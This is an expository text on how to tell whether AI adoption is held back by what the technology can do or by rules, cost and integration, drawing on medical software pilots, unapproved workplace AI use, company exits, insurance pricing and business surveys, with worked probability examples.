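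This is close to the thought experiment in which every barrier is removed. If Danish law and every Danish hospital had accepted the software, radiologists would still have read 92 percent of these X-rays. That share depends on how ill the patients are, and these were unusually ill. In a clinic where 80 percent of X-rays are normal, the same software would clear about 22 percent of all X-rays (0.28 × 0.8). That would be a useful saving, but capability would still limit most of the job.

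A CE mark also only allows a company to sell the product, and national rules may still require a doctor to evaluate X-rays. An investigator who finds that few hospitals in a country use such software has to check those rules before concluding that hospitals don't want it.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone furthest in letting software make a medical decision. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal law do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but that Utah officials waived the requirements and the FDA signalled that it would not intervene. Doctronic's software questions patients and reviews their prescription history, then recommends a renewal or refers the case to a doctor. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common medicines and excludes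 pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* (2026) gives results for the first five months as percentages. Per 1,000 requests, they work out as follows.

| | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Software referred the case to a doctor | 193 | 87 | 280 |

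So about two-thirds of renewals could have gone through without a doctor, and a less cautious version might have handled some of the 87 unnecessary referrals. In the 65 disputed cases, the doctors wanted more information, such as laboratory results. That might be a serious weakness or no worse than ordinary practice, since the published figures don't include how often doctors renew such prescriptions without the same checks. The doctors also judged each case from information the software had gathered, which may have made them too ready to agree with it. A blind review of a mixture of human and software decisions would address both problems.

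The waiver has shifted little work to the software so far, because doctors still review every recommendation. The plan was to let the software work alone in a class of medicine once doctors had reviewed 250 prescriptions in that class. By the rule used for cars, 250 cases without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about 1.2 percent (3 ÷ 250). In April the state's medical licensing board asked for the pilot to be suspended, and said it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Low use in Utah would be weak evidence of limited capability, because the state has lifted the ban but kept the supervision.

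### Why failure is stronger evidence than success

AI can be widely used in a place with looser rules for reasons unrelated to those rules. High wages make any substitute for workers more attractive. Where nobody is available to read X-rays, as in some tuberculosis programmes, buyers will accept software that a well-staffed hospital would reject. Governments and investors may also subsidise an industry they want to build. Aurora had $2 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $270 million, so its customers' orders do not show that driverless freight pays for itself.

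Companies also choose easy places first. Aurora is expanding across the southern United States, where snow is rare. By late 2025 Kodiak had 10 driverless trucks working for Atlas Energy Solutions, which supplies sand to oilfields, but it did not expect to start driverless long-haul service until the second half of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. If a company picks a state for its weather and the state's lawmakers welcome the business, good results there may be due more to the weather than to the law.

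Most of these influences make a system look better than it is, so failure in a permissive place is stronger evidence than success. Suppose an investigator estimates that a system held back mainly by rules would have a 90 percent chance of spreading in a large, permissive market within several years. A system held back by capability might still have a 40 percent chance of appearing to succeed there because of easy conditions or generous funding. If the investigator starts with a 50 percent probability that rules are the obstacle, wide use raises it to 69 percent, because the likelihood ratio is 90/40 = 2.25. Little use lowers it to 14 percent, because the ratio is 10/60, or about 0.17.

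The years when Texas allowed driverless trucks but companies kept drivers in them are evidence of this stronger kind. The evidence would be much weaker if the market there were too small to repay the cost of building a product, or if Texas had changed its rule only a few months earlier. Low use where the rules are looser is also evidence only against the differing rule as the explanation. A barrier that both places share, such as a federal requirement or an insurer's refusal, could keep a good system out of both.

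## Looking at unsanctioned and consumer use

Some workers and consumers use AI without the approval of an employer, profession or regulator. This unsanctioned use partly shows what would happen in the same workplace if the barrier disappeared.

Suppose a worker pays for a chatbot herself, runs it on her own phone and risks discipline if her manager finds out. She would stop if it weren't worth the money, effort and risk. If many of her colleagues do the same while the company has approved no AI at all, poor output is unlikely to be the company's main reason for holding back. Slow approval, contracts or worry about confidential data are more likely reasons. This applies only to the tasks she uses the chatbot for and the way she uses it.

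### Workers and unapproved tools

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people around the world, in which 58 percent of employees regularly used AI at work. Free public tools were more common than employer-provided tools (70 percent against 42 percent). About 44 percent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policy, and 61 percent had avoided revealing their use.

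Estimates of unapproved use vary with the question asked. Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* describes a survey of 6,000 employees by the computer maker Lenovo, which found that between a fifth and a third of workers use AI outside the control of their IT departments. MarketingProfs reports that 59 percent used unapproved tools in a Cybernews survey of 1,003 employed Americans. But 57 percent of the workers in that survey said their direct manager knew about the unapproved tools and supported their use. Those workers run little risk, so their use is weaker evidence of the tool's value than secret use would be. It still suggests a deployment barrier, because formal approval lags behind what managers already accept.

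### Clinicians and general chatbots

Two surveys of British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors), taken a year apart, show how fast use of generative AI can grow without much official encouragement. *General practitioners' adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,005 GPs in January 2025. *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession* (Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,004 GPs surveyed in January 2026. The table converts their counts into shares of all GPs surveyed.

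| Used in clinical practice | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any generative AI | 25% | 52% |
| ChatGPT | 18% | 35% |
| Heidi Health, which drafts notes from consultations | 4% | 24% |
| Any tool, to suggest possible diagnoses | 7% | 14% |

In the 2025 survey, 85 percent said their employer had not encouraged them to use these tools, but only 3 percent said their employer had forbidden it. So most of these doctors were acting without approval but not breaking a ban. Many were partners in their practices, so they had no employer to ask. Both surveys drew on volunteers from an online network for doctors, who may be keener on technology than other GPs. The rise between the surveys is more trustworthy than the level in either one, because the method stayed much the same.

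American figures are higher but come from weaker samples. In *Workplace Policy Awareness, Training, and Supervisory Support*, 65 percent of 1,136 nurses on a commercial survey panel had used generative AI for a work task in the past year. In *Patterns of AI Use in Clinical Work by Hospitalists*, 36 of 54 clinicians at one hospital used AI in clinical work.

The GP figures are good evidence that lack of permission was not the main obstacle to using the tools for drafting letters and notes, the most common uses. They are much weaker evidence about diagnosis. Few GPs were under a ban, but most did not use the tools to diagnose.

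### The NANDA report

The best-known claim about unsanctioned use comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), the MIT report that also supplied Costa's figure of 95 percent. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects. They write that only 40 percent of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers at more than 90 percent regularly used personal tools.

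Their chart labels the 90 percent as a share of employees, which is a much stronger claim. If only one worker in ten used personal tools, researchers who questioned 22 workers at each company would still find at least one user at about 90 percent of companies (1 − 0.9²² = 0.90). The published text does not make clear which reading is right.

The 95 percent figure has a similar problem. For two kinds of product, Challapally and colleagues give the share of organisations that reached each stage.

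| Stage | General chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |

Of all organisations, 40 percent never investigated a task-specific tool, another 40 percent investigated one but ran no pilot, and 15 percent ran a pilot that did not succeed. These groups make up the 95 percent without a successful tool. Among the 20 percent that ran a pilot, the failure rate was 75 percent (15 ÷ 20), compared with 20 percent for general chatbots.

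Even the 75 percent is uncertain. Challapally and colleagues counted a tool as successful only if users or executives described a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a modest gain counted as failure. They relied on interviews rather than company accounts, and concede that six months may be too short to judge a complex system. If the percentages refer to the 52 organisations, 5 percent is two or three of them, and the true share could easily be above 10 percent. Fortune (2025) helped spread the claim that about 5 percent of pilots succeed, but gave a different sample of 150 interviews and 350 employees.

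Challapally and colleagues conclude that AI tools fail because they don't remember, learn or fit into existing work. Project NANDA builds infrastructure for networks of AI agents, and the report lists NANDA among the frameworks that will decide which companies succeed. This interest is a reason to want independent evidence, though the conclusion may still be right.

The report is more useful on how individuals divide their work. One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a contract-analysis tool, but she drafted with ChatGPT because she found its output better. She would not trust it with sensitive contracts, because it forgot clients' preferences and repeated its mistakes. Similarly, 70 percent of the business users Challapally and colleagues questioned preferred AI for quick tasks such as emails, while 90 percent preferred a person for complex projects.

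Challapally and colleagues treat the lack of memory as separate from model quality. Under the definitions used here, it is a capability limit, because a system that cannot keep track of a client cannot do the whole job. The lawyer's use of ChatGPT suggests that the same profession faces a deployment limit for first drafts and a capability limit for sensitive contracts.

### What consumers ask

Consumers face fewer barriers than employees because licensing laws mostly restrict who may sell professional advice, not who may ask a chatbot for it. Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations with its chatbot Claude and found that personal use rose from about 35 percent on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. Medical questions, emotional support and investment advice were among the topics that increased. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, the share of conversations about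 tax was eight times its average in May.

People are therefore taking questions to a chatbot that they might otherwise take to a doctor or an accountant. The logs don't show whether they followed the answers or also saw a professional. Someone who asks about a rash on a Sunday may be comparing the chatbot with waiting until Monday, which is a much lower standard than a doctor's examination. Heavy consumer use is good evidence of unmet demand for advice but weak evidence that a chatbot could replace a professional.

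### Observed and theoretical use by occupation

In another study, Anthropic compared the tasks people use Claude for at work with those that language models could in theory speed up. The theoretical figure uses earlier ratings of tasks in about 800 American occupations. A task scores 1 if a language model alone could at least double the speed of the work, 0.5 if it would need extra software, and 0 otherwise. The observed figure counts tasks that appear often enough in Claude's work traffic, giving full weight to automated use and half weight to use in which a person works alongside the model. For computer and mathematical jobs, the theoretical figure was 94 percent and the observed figure was 33 percent.

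Deployment barriers don't explain the whole 61-point gap. A task counts as feasible if AI could double a worker's speed, which is a far lower standard than AI doing the task alone. The observed figure gives collaborative use about half weight, so it would reach only about 50 percent even if people used Claude collaboratively on every feasible task. It also excludes work done with rival chatbots. Anthropic lists model limitations as a possible cause of the gap, along with law, software requirements and the need for human checking.

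The comparison is more useful for single tasks. Authorising drug refills is rated fully feasible, but Anthropic had not seen Claude doing it. In Utah, where the state waived the legal obstacle, doctors agreed with the software's recommendation to renew in about two-thirds of requests. Together these findings suggest that the law keeps software from handling a large share of refills elsewhere, although missing links to pharmacy systems could also explain why the task is absent from Claude's logs.

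### What use cannot show

People can gain a lot from a tool that is far too unreliable to work alone. Suppose a doctor takes 15 minutes to write a referral letter. Requesting and checking a chatbot's draft takes 5 minutes, and one draft in five is so poor that she writes the letter herself. Her average is 5 + 0.2 × 15 = 8 minutes, so she saves almost half her time. She would still save a minute per letter even if 60 percent of the drafts were useless.

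Users also choose which parts of the job to hand over. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026) lists the usual unsanctioned tasks as drafting and summarising documents, writing and reviewing code, analysing data and preparing presentations, along with customer messages and some decision support. A person can usually check or correct such work before it causes harm. Unsanctioned use cannot show how the tool would handle the cases that workers kept for themselves.

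Workers may also misjudge the benefit, as METR found when it compared developers' impressions of their speed with measured times. Rare errors are even harder for them to judge. Someone who has sent 200 unchecked drafts without a serious mistake can rule out only error rates above about 1.5 percent (3 ÷ 200).

A lack of unsanctioned use can also be uninformative. A doctor can open ChatGPT in a browser, but nobody can secretly run a driverless taxi service, and a radiologist may have no way to connect unapproved software to the hospital's scanners. In those fields, there would be almost no unsanctioned use whether or not the AI was capable.

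### Making the signal sharper

An investigator can learn more by separating the tasks people hand over completely from those they check. For *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used generative AI for clinical documents at least weekly. These 56 said they checked an average of 70 percent of outputs line by line, and 64 percent of them reported at least one error that could have affected a patient. They kept using the tool, which suggests that the drafts were worth having despite the errors, but their checking suggests that most did not consider it ready to work alone.

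Work that users leave unchecked may still contain errors. In the Romanian survey, users who trusted the tools more checked less, but the survey did not test whether their trust was justified. An expert should therefore review a random sample of the unchecked outputs, as with car trips that had no interventions. If the outputs' error rate is similar to that of unaided staff, the fact that users hand over the task completely is strong evidence that the AI can do it.

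How much work people delegate to AI also depends on the product. The median Claude conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds in Anthropic's chat products, but a single human prompt in Claude Code, its tool for longer automated tasks. Across all tasks, the difference in autonomy persisted when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. Comparisons of how much people delegate in different years should therefore stay within one product, or an investigator may mistake the effect of a new interface for that of a better model.

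Checking AI output can limit the gain even where people delegate freely. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that non-technical employees would need half of their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. As with OpenAI's agents, few outside barriers apply, so the need for human attention is partly a capability limit. Even with a perfect model, people would still have to do some of this reading to know what their agents have done.

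Repeat use shows whether interest lasts after the novelty wears off. The best evidence comes from following the same people on the same task for several months and recording why any of them stop. A worker who quits ChatGPT and goes back to writing without AI may have rejected AI, but one who quits because the employer bought an approved equivalent has not. The British GP surveys were anonymous, so they could not track whether individuals kept using AI from year to year.

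A ban makes using AI riskier, so use that continues under one is stronger evidence of its value. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), a study of blind and low-vision software professionals, five of the eight whose companies prohibited generative AI admitted using it secretly. Some feared that giving it up would make them slower than their colleagues. But this is only eight people, and AI may be more useful to people whose other tools are hard to use. In the 2025 GP survey, doctors under a ban reported more use than the others, but there were only 35 of them, and their employers may have imposed the bans because staff were already using the tools.

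The reason for a ban also matters. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that Samsung prohibited generative AI in 2023 after employees uploaded confidential source code to a public chatbot. This suggests that the problem was data security, which an approved private version might solve, rather than poor output.

Buying an AI tool is weak evidence of its capability, because most of these tools are free or cheap. A $20 monthly subscription costs someone who earns $40 an hour half an hour's pay, so buying one shows only that the tool is worth more than that to them. The evidence is stronger when people give up something expensive for the tool. A family that stops paying an accountant after a year of asking a chatbot its tax questions shows far more confidence in the answers, but an investigator would still have to check the tax returns to see whether the answers were right.

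## Reading company exits, insurance prices and investment

Car makers, insurers and investors can lose billions by misjudging a technology, so they have more reason to study it closely than a worker who pays $20 a month for a chatbot. But their decisions also depend on competitors, courts and interest rates, so an investigator has to separate these influences from their view of the technology.

### Why companies leave

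Companies fail in thriving industries too, so one exit is weak evidence. Suppose ten companies enter a field. If the technology can work, each has a 70 percent chance of giving up within ten years, and if it can't, all of them will. One exit has a likelihood ratio of 0.7, which lowers a 50 percent probability that the technology can work to 41 percent. If all ten leave, the ratio is 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, and the probability falls below 3 percent. This assumes the companies decide independently, but often they don't, because a slump in share prices can push several out in the same year.

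When a company leaves a market, the investigator should list the companies that stayed under the same rules. If one of them is expanding, the rules are unlikely to be the main reason for the exit, and the departing company's own technology, finances or priorities are more likely causes. If every company leaves, even from places with loose rules and willing customers, the problem is probably the technology or its cost.

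Ford began backing the self-driving company Argo AI in 2017. Just Auto reports that Ford expected at the time to bring cars to market broadly by 2021 that would need no driver within a set operating domain. Volkswagen joined in 2020 with $1 billion in cash and a self-driving unit worth $1.6 billion. In October 2022 the two owners closed Argo, which had more than 2,000 workers, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, as Naughton and Raymunt (2022) reported in *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*.

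Ford's executives gave several reasons. Doug Field, the head of technology, said building a robotaxi for a dense city was harder than putting a man on the moon, which describes a capability limit. John Lawler, the finance chief, expected to wait more than five years for a return. Jim Farley, the chief executive, said the work needed billions more and that Ford would not necessarily have to create the technology itself. Farley's remark suggests he doubted the investment more than the technology, since Ford could only buy a system later if somebody built one.

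Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian along a San Francisco street and California suspended its permits. In December 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxis, citing the time and resources needed to expand and growing competition (GM, 2024). It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. According to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*, Cruise had lost more than $10 billion since 2016 and earned less than $500 million.

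Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra* noted that GM was retreating just as Waymo moved into more cities. Waymo's driverless total passed 170 million miles a year later and 271 million by June 2026. Waymo and GM's Cruise had both operated in San Francisco under the same state agencies, so California's rules alone cannot explain why Cruise closed. A regulator did suspend Cruise, but after a serious failure by the company. GM's complaint about competition suggests that the technology works, because a rival without a working product would be little threat.

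Argo's closure was harder to interpret at the time. No robotaxi service was large in October 2022, and investors were leaving the whole industry, so a forecaster could reasonably have taken the closure as evidence against the technology. Farley also said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were a long way off. Four years later, Waymo's cars carry paying passengers in 14 cities, but it is still unclear whether such a service can make money at scale.

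Even a company with strong technology may leave a field. Waymo stopped developing driverless trucks in 2023 to concentrate on taxis. Texas allowed driverless trucks at the time, and Aurora continued to work on them there.

### Companies that brought people back

A company that installs AI and then brings people back has already dealt with permission and integration, so its reversal more likely reflects how well the system worked. Three well-known cases come from customer service, where few laws require a person to do the job.

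Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in early 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said focusing too much on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began hiring people so that customers could always reach one. This suggests the assistant was good enough for many routine questions but not for the rest.

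Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union replied that calls were rising and that managers were offering overtime. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. The bank had overestimated how much work the bot would remove, but the bot may not have performed badly. Calls could have risen because the bot frustrated customers or because more customers needed help. To tell which, the investigator would need to know how many people called again after speaking to the bot.

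McDonald's decided in June 2024 to end a test of IBM's automated order-taking at more than 100 American drive-throughs, after customers posted videos of badly wrong orders. The company still expected to use voice ordering one day, and rivals such as Wendy's continued with their own systems, so the decision is better evidence about IBM's product than about automated ordering in general. All three systems date from 2025 or earlier, so an investigator should check whether these companies have since tried again with newer models.

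### What an insurance price measures

A liability insurer pays when its customer is legally responsible for harm. Its expected cost per mile is the number of claims per mile multiplied by the average payout. To set the premium, the insurer adds expenses, profit and a margin for uncertainty.

The best evidence on the number of claims is a study by Waymo and Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) used liability claims as a stand-in for crashes that were Waymo's fault. It compared Waymo's claims over 25.3 million driverless miles in four cities with a human baseline drawn from more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. It also compared Waymo with people driving 2018–2021 models that had features such as automatic emergency braking. The last column of the table follows from the percentage reductions in the study.

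| Claims over 25.3 million miles | Waymo | All human drivers | Drivers of newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | 78 | about 64 |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 26 | about 20 |

Waymo had 88 percent fewer property claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers as a whole. The claims data add to its crash record, which counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, notes that the federal crash reports show more than ten times as many events per mile as the liability claims.

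Waymo helped produce the study, and both injury claims were still open when it appeared. Injury claims can be filed long after a crash. But Waymo would have needed 18 injury claims instead of two for luck to be a plausible explanation at the usual 5 percent threshold.

The study measured claims, not premiums, and premiums can be high even when claims are rare. Suppose the average injury claim against a human driver costs $30,000. The 26 claims expected from human drivers would cost $780,000, or 3.1 cents a mile, and Waymo's two would cost 0.24 cents a mile at the same payout. If courts awarded ten times as much against a large company, Waymo's claims would cost 2.4 cents a mile, about three-quarters of the human figure, even though it had a thirteenth as many claims. A high premium is therefore evidence of limited capability only if claims are frequent. If claims are rare but payouts are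 large, the problem is legal exposure, which is a deployment limit.

Premiums can also stay high because insurers have too little experience of a system. Jang applies credibility theory, the standard method for combining a small record with a larger one:

estimate = *Z* × (the city's own rate) + (1 − *Z*) × (the average rate for all cities)

The weight *Z* runs from 0 to 1 and rises as a city's record grows. Waymo's cars had 2.90 reported crashes per million miles in Phoenix, against an average of 5.59 in the four cities studied. Phoenix had the longest record, but its weight was only 0.46, compared with 0.12 for Austin. The estimated rate for Phoenix was therefore 4.37, about 50 percent above its reported rate. An insurer using this method would price the cars in Phoenix as riskier than their own record suggests.

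A car has no crash record in a new city. For Boston, Jang's model gave a 95 percent range from 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles. The middle estimate, 1.2, looks too low next to the rates in existing cities, but the wide range shows how little an insurer would know. Each software release adds uncertainty because it may change the risk. A high insurance price in a car's first year in a city is therefore weak evidence against the car, but it would be much stronger evidence if the price stayed high after tens of millions of miles with no unusual payouts.

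### Discounts for automated driving

In January 2026 the insurer Lemonade cut its per-mile price by about half for miles Tesla owners drive with Full Self-Driving on, according to Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026). Claims Journal's *Lemonade Launching Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026) reported that Lemonade gets vehicle data through a collaboration with Tesla and expects to cut prices further as the software improves.

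The discount applies to a car whose driver must supervise it, so it is little evidence of how the software would drive alone. It may not even be evidence that the software helps. If owners use the software mostly on roads that are half as risky, half price is correct for those miles even if the software prevents no crashes. InsideEVs noted that it was unclear what data Lemonade was relying on.

Lemonade may also have cut its price to win customers. Tesla's own insurer, which presumably sees at least as much data, offers up to 10 percent off, according to Electrek. An investigator should ask for claims per mile with the software on and off, on the same kinds of road, before treating a discount as evidence of safety.

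### Refusing to insure AI

From late 2025, some liability insurers moved to exclude AI altogether. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from standard company policies. WR Berkley's exclusion would apply to any actual or alleged use of AI, however well the system worked. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusion.

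In January 2026 Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard wording for American insurers, issued optional forms that exclude generative AI. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the forms' definition, which covers systems that are trained on data and can create content or responses. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) cites a lawyer who had seen a growing number of insurers file to use the forms. By November the exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies, according to Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026).

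An insurer may refuse to cover a system because it cannot estimate the risk or because it fears that many customers will claim at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million loss from an AI mistake. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the mistakes are independent, its annual payments will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all 1,000 companies use the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. The average loss and the quality of the model are the same in both cases, but far fewer insurers could survive the second.

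Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon described this problem to the Financial Times, saying insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company but feared a failure in a widely used model that caused thousands of claims. Shared failures are a weakness of AI, as the San Francisco power cut showed, but insurers would have the same fear about a model that made fewer mistakes than people.

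An exclusion that applies to good and bad systems alike therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1. It can still limit deployment, because a company without cover may decide not to use a system that works. John Doyle, the chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could cause real confusion, as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*.

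Driverless cars are in a better position because accidents involving them often fit within existing liability policies, according to the law firm Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026). The paper also compares the AI exclusions with insurers' earlier treatment of pollution and cyber risks, and notes that insurers are trying to sell AI cover separately. Once they do, their prices will be more informative than the exclusions, especially if they charge less for systems with better records.

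### What investment shows

Investors value companies partly on expectations about the future, which can change much faster than the technology. Around 2021 they valued Cruise and Waymo at about $30 billion each, so the valuations did not indicate which would survive. Naughton and Raymunt report that Aurora's shares fell about 80 percent in 2022, and that Intel listed its self-driving business, Mobileye, at less than half of the $50 billion it had reportedly wanted less than a year earlier. The companies' systems had not become several times worse in a year, and by 2026 Aurora was running trucks in Texas with nobody behind the wheel.

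Money from an owner can also make a weak business look strong. Cruise lost more than $20 for every dollar it earned, so the size of its fleet reflected GM's willingness to fund it, not customer demand. An investigator can check for this by asking whether customers would still pay if the price covered the full cost.

Operating data show more directly what the money has bought. Hubbard's analysis of Waymo's California filings can be used to compare two quarters of 2026. The rides and miles for the second quarter are calculated from the percentage changes he gives.

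| Waymo in California | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | about 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | about 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles with no rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Miles driven per mile with a rider | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Remote-assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |

Waymo drove 18 percent more miles but gave 3 percent fewer rides. If a car costs a dollar a mile to run, the cost of carrying a passenger one mile rose from $1.70 to $1.92. Remote staff still helped a stopped car about once every 200 miles, so empty driving also took up their time.

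An investor who saw only one of these figures might conclude from the mileage that demand was booming, or from the empty miles that investment had outpaced demand. Hubbard offers several possible reasons for the empty miles, including a fleet that grew through a slow summer, cars moving into position for new territory, and a gradual return to freeways after the pause. Rides in September were 50 percent above a year earlier. Collisions per mile fell over the quarter, so the cars seem to have improved while the business became less efficient.

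Taxis with human drivers also travel empty between fares, so the investigator needs their share of empty miles for comparison. If Waymo's share is still near half after its new territories open, and taxis in the same cities have a much lower share, weak demand or poor fleet management would be a more likely cause than the driving software.

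## Asking practitioners, buyers and developers

A company's filings can show that its cars are driving empty, but only the people who run the fleet are likely to know why. Practitioners, buyers and developers also see failures that are never published, such as a fracture that the software missed and a colleague caught in time. But most published surveys of these groups use questions too broad to separate a capability limit from a deployment limit, and each group has its own reasons to favour one answer.

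### How a respondent's position affects the answer

A radiologist has a job to protect and may notice a program's mistakes more readily than her own. A developer would rather blame a regulator than its own product. A buyer who rejected a product may give an easy reason, such as privacy, that offends nobody and needs no evidence.

Forecasts also depend on the forecaster's position in the firm. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), executives expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7 percent over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent.

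Vendors also choose which benefit to talk about. Issue Number One, a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school, quoted Qure.ai founder Prashant Warier as saying that his company's products help more with earlier diagnosis than with reducing workload. In the LungIMPACT trial, which used the company's qXR software, faster reports did not lead to significantly earlier diagnoses.

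Costa leads company AI projects for a living and blames deployment when such projects fail. A firm that finds a model too weak in a first test may never hire anyone to deploy it, so Costa would see few of those cases.

An answer that goes against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence than one that serves it. Suppose 80 percent of developers would blame regulation if it really were the obstacle, and 55 percent would blame it even if the obstacle were their technology. The rest would blame the technology. If the two explanations start out equally likely, hearing a developer blame regulation raises the probability of a deployment limit from 50 to 59 percent (a likelihood ratio of 80/55, or about 1.5). Hearing one blame the technology raises the probability of a capability limit from 50 to 69 percent (a ratio of 45/20, or 2.25). Asking a hundred developers adds less than it seems to, because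 they all share the same interest.

### Why American firms say they don't use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys about 1.2 million businesses, and it added detailed questions on AI between November 2025 and February 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses answered, or roughly 10 percent. A sample that large has little random error, but it doesn't correct for differences between firms that answer and firms that don't. If 18 percent of those that answered used AI and only 14 percent of the others did, the true figure would be 14.4 percent. The Bureau weights the answers to reduce this error (Malik, 2025, *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America*), but weighting can't remove it entirely.

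The Bureau asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months for their reasons. *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using AI* (Smith, 2026) reports the answers from North Carolina, where rates of use and planned use are close to the national rates. The last column is this reference's own classification.

| Reason | Share of North Carolina firms with no plans | Points to |
|---|---|---|
| Not applicable to the business | 63% | Unclear |
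| Lack of knowledge | 22% | Unclear |
| Privacy or security | 22% | Deployment |
| Technology not mature enough | 13% | Capability |
| Too expensive | 7% | Deployment |
| Lack of skilled staff | 6% | Deployment |

Smith points out in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that firms could choose more than one reason, so between 63 and 85 percent of these firms gave at least one reason that fits either explanation. Smith concludes that relevance is a bigger barrier than cost. That is a fair reading of the answers, but it doesn't explain why AI seems irrelevant to these firms.

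A roofer who answers "not applicable" may mean that no software can lay a roof, which is a capability limit, or may never have thought of using a chatbot to write estimates, which is a deployment limit. Nationally, 38 percent of firms in the information industry used AI, compared with 9 percent in construction, so some "not applicable" answers probably reflect physical work that AI can't do.

"Lack of trust" is just as ambiguous. One doctor may distrust a program because she saw it miss a tumour, and another because he has never tried it. In a McKinsey survey of more than 10,000 leaders, described in *Building the AI-powered organization*, "concerns about AI itself" were among the top barriers, and that phrase could cover both doctors.

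Other surveys give clearer answers. The European Central Bank found that firms mainly named skill shortages, data privacy and incompatible systems as obstacles, all of which are deployment limits if the answers are accurate. *Why your employees aren’t using AI* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup survey in which nearly half of American workers who don't use AI cited ethical objections or worries about privacy and security. A better model would not remove an ethical objection, so that reason also points to deployment.

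### How many firms use AI

An investigator needs an adoption figure to say that a field lags at all, and recent surveys disagree by a factor of about five.

| Survey | Who answered | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US employers, counted equally | Any business function in the past two weeks | 18% |
| Census Bureau | The same firms, weighted by employees | The same | 32% |
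| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries | The business uses AI | 69% |
| ECB | About 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries | Any level of use | About 70% |
| ECB | The same firms | "Significant" use | 7% |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people worldwide | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

The 32 percent comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, and the 69 percent from American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Malik attributes part of an earlier gap between the Census and McKinsey figures to the larger share of big companies in McKinsey's survey. The ECB's two figures differ tenfold even though they come from the same firms, so a forecaster should decide how much use counts as adoption before calling a field slow.

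Rewording a survey question can also make behaviour appear to change. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking whether it used AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026), so figures from before and after that month are not comparable.

### What people who have tried the tools report

Radiologists who have used AI can describe its mistakes, unlike a firm that has never tried it. Issue Number One cites a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology in which 70 percent of radiologists viewed AI tools positively but only 46 percent said the tools' overall accuracy met expectations. This is modest evidence of a capability limit. Expectations may have been too high, the products have changed since 2024, and tools that fall short of expectations might still be as accurate as a typical radiologist.

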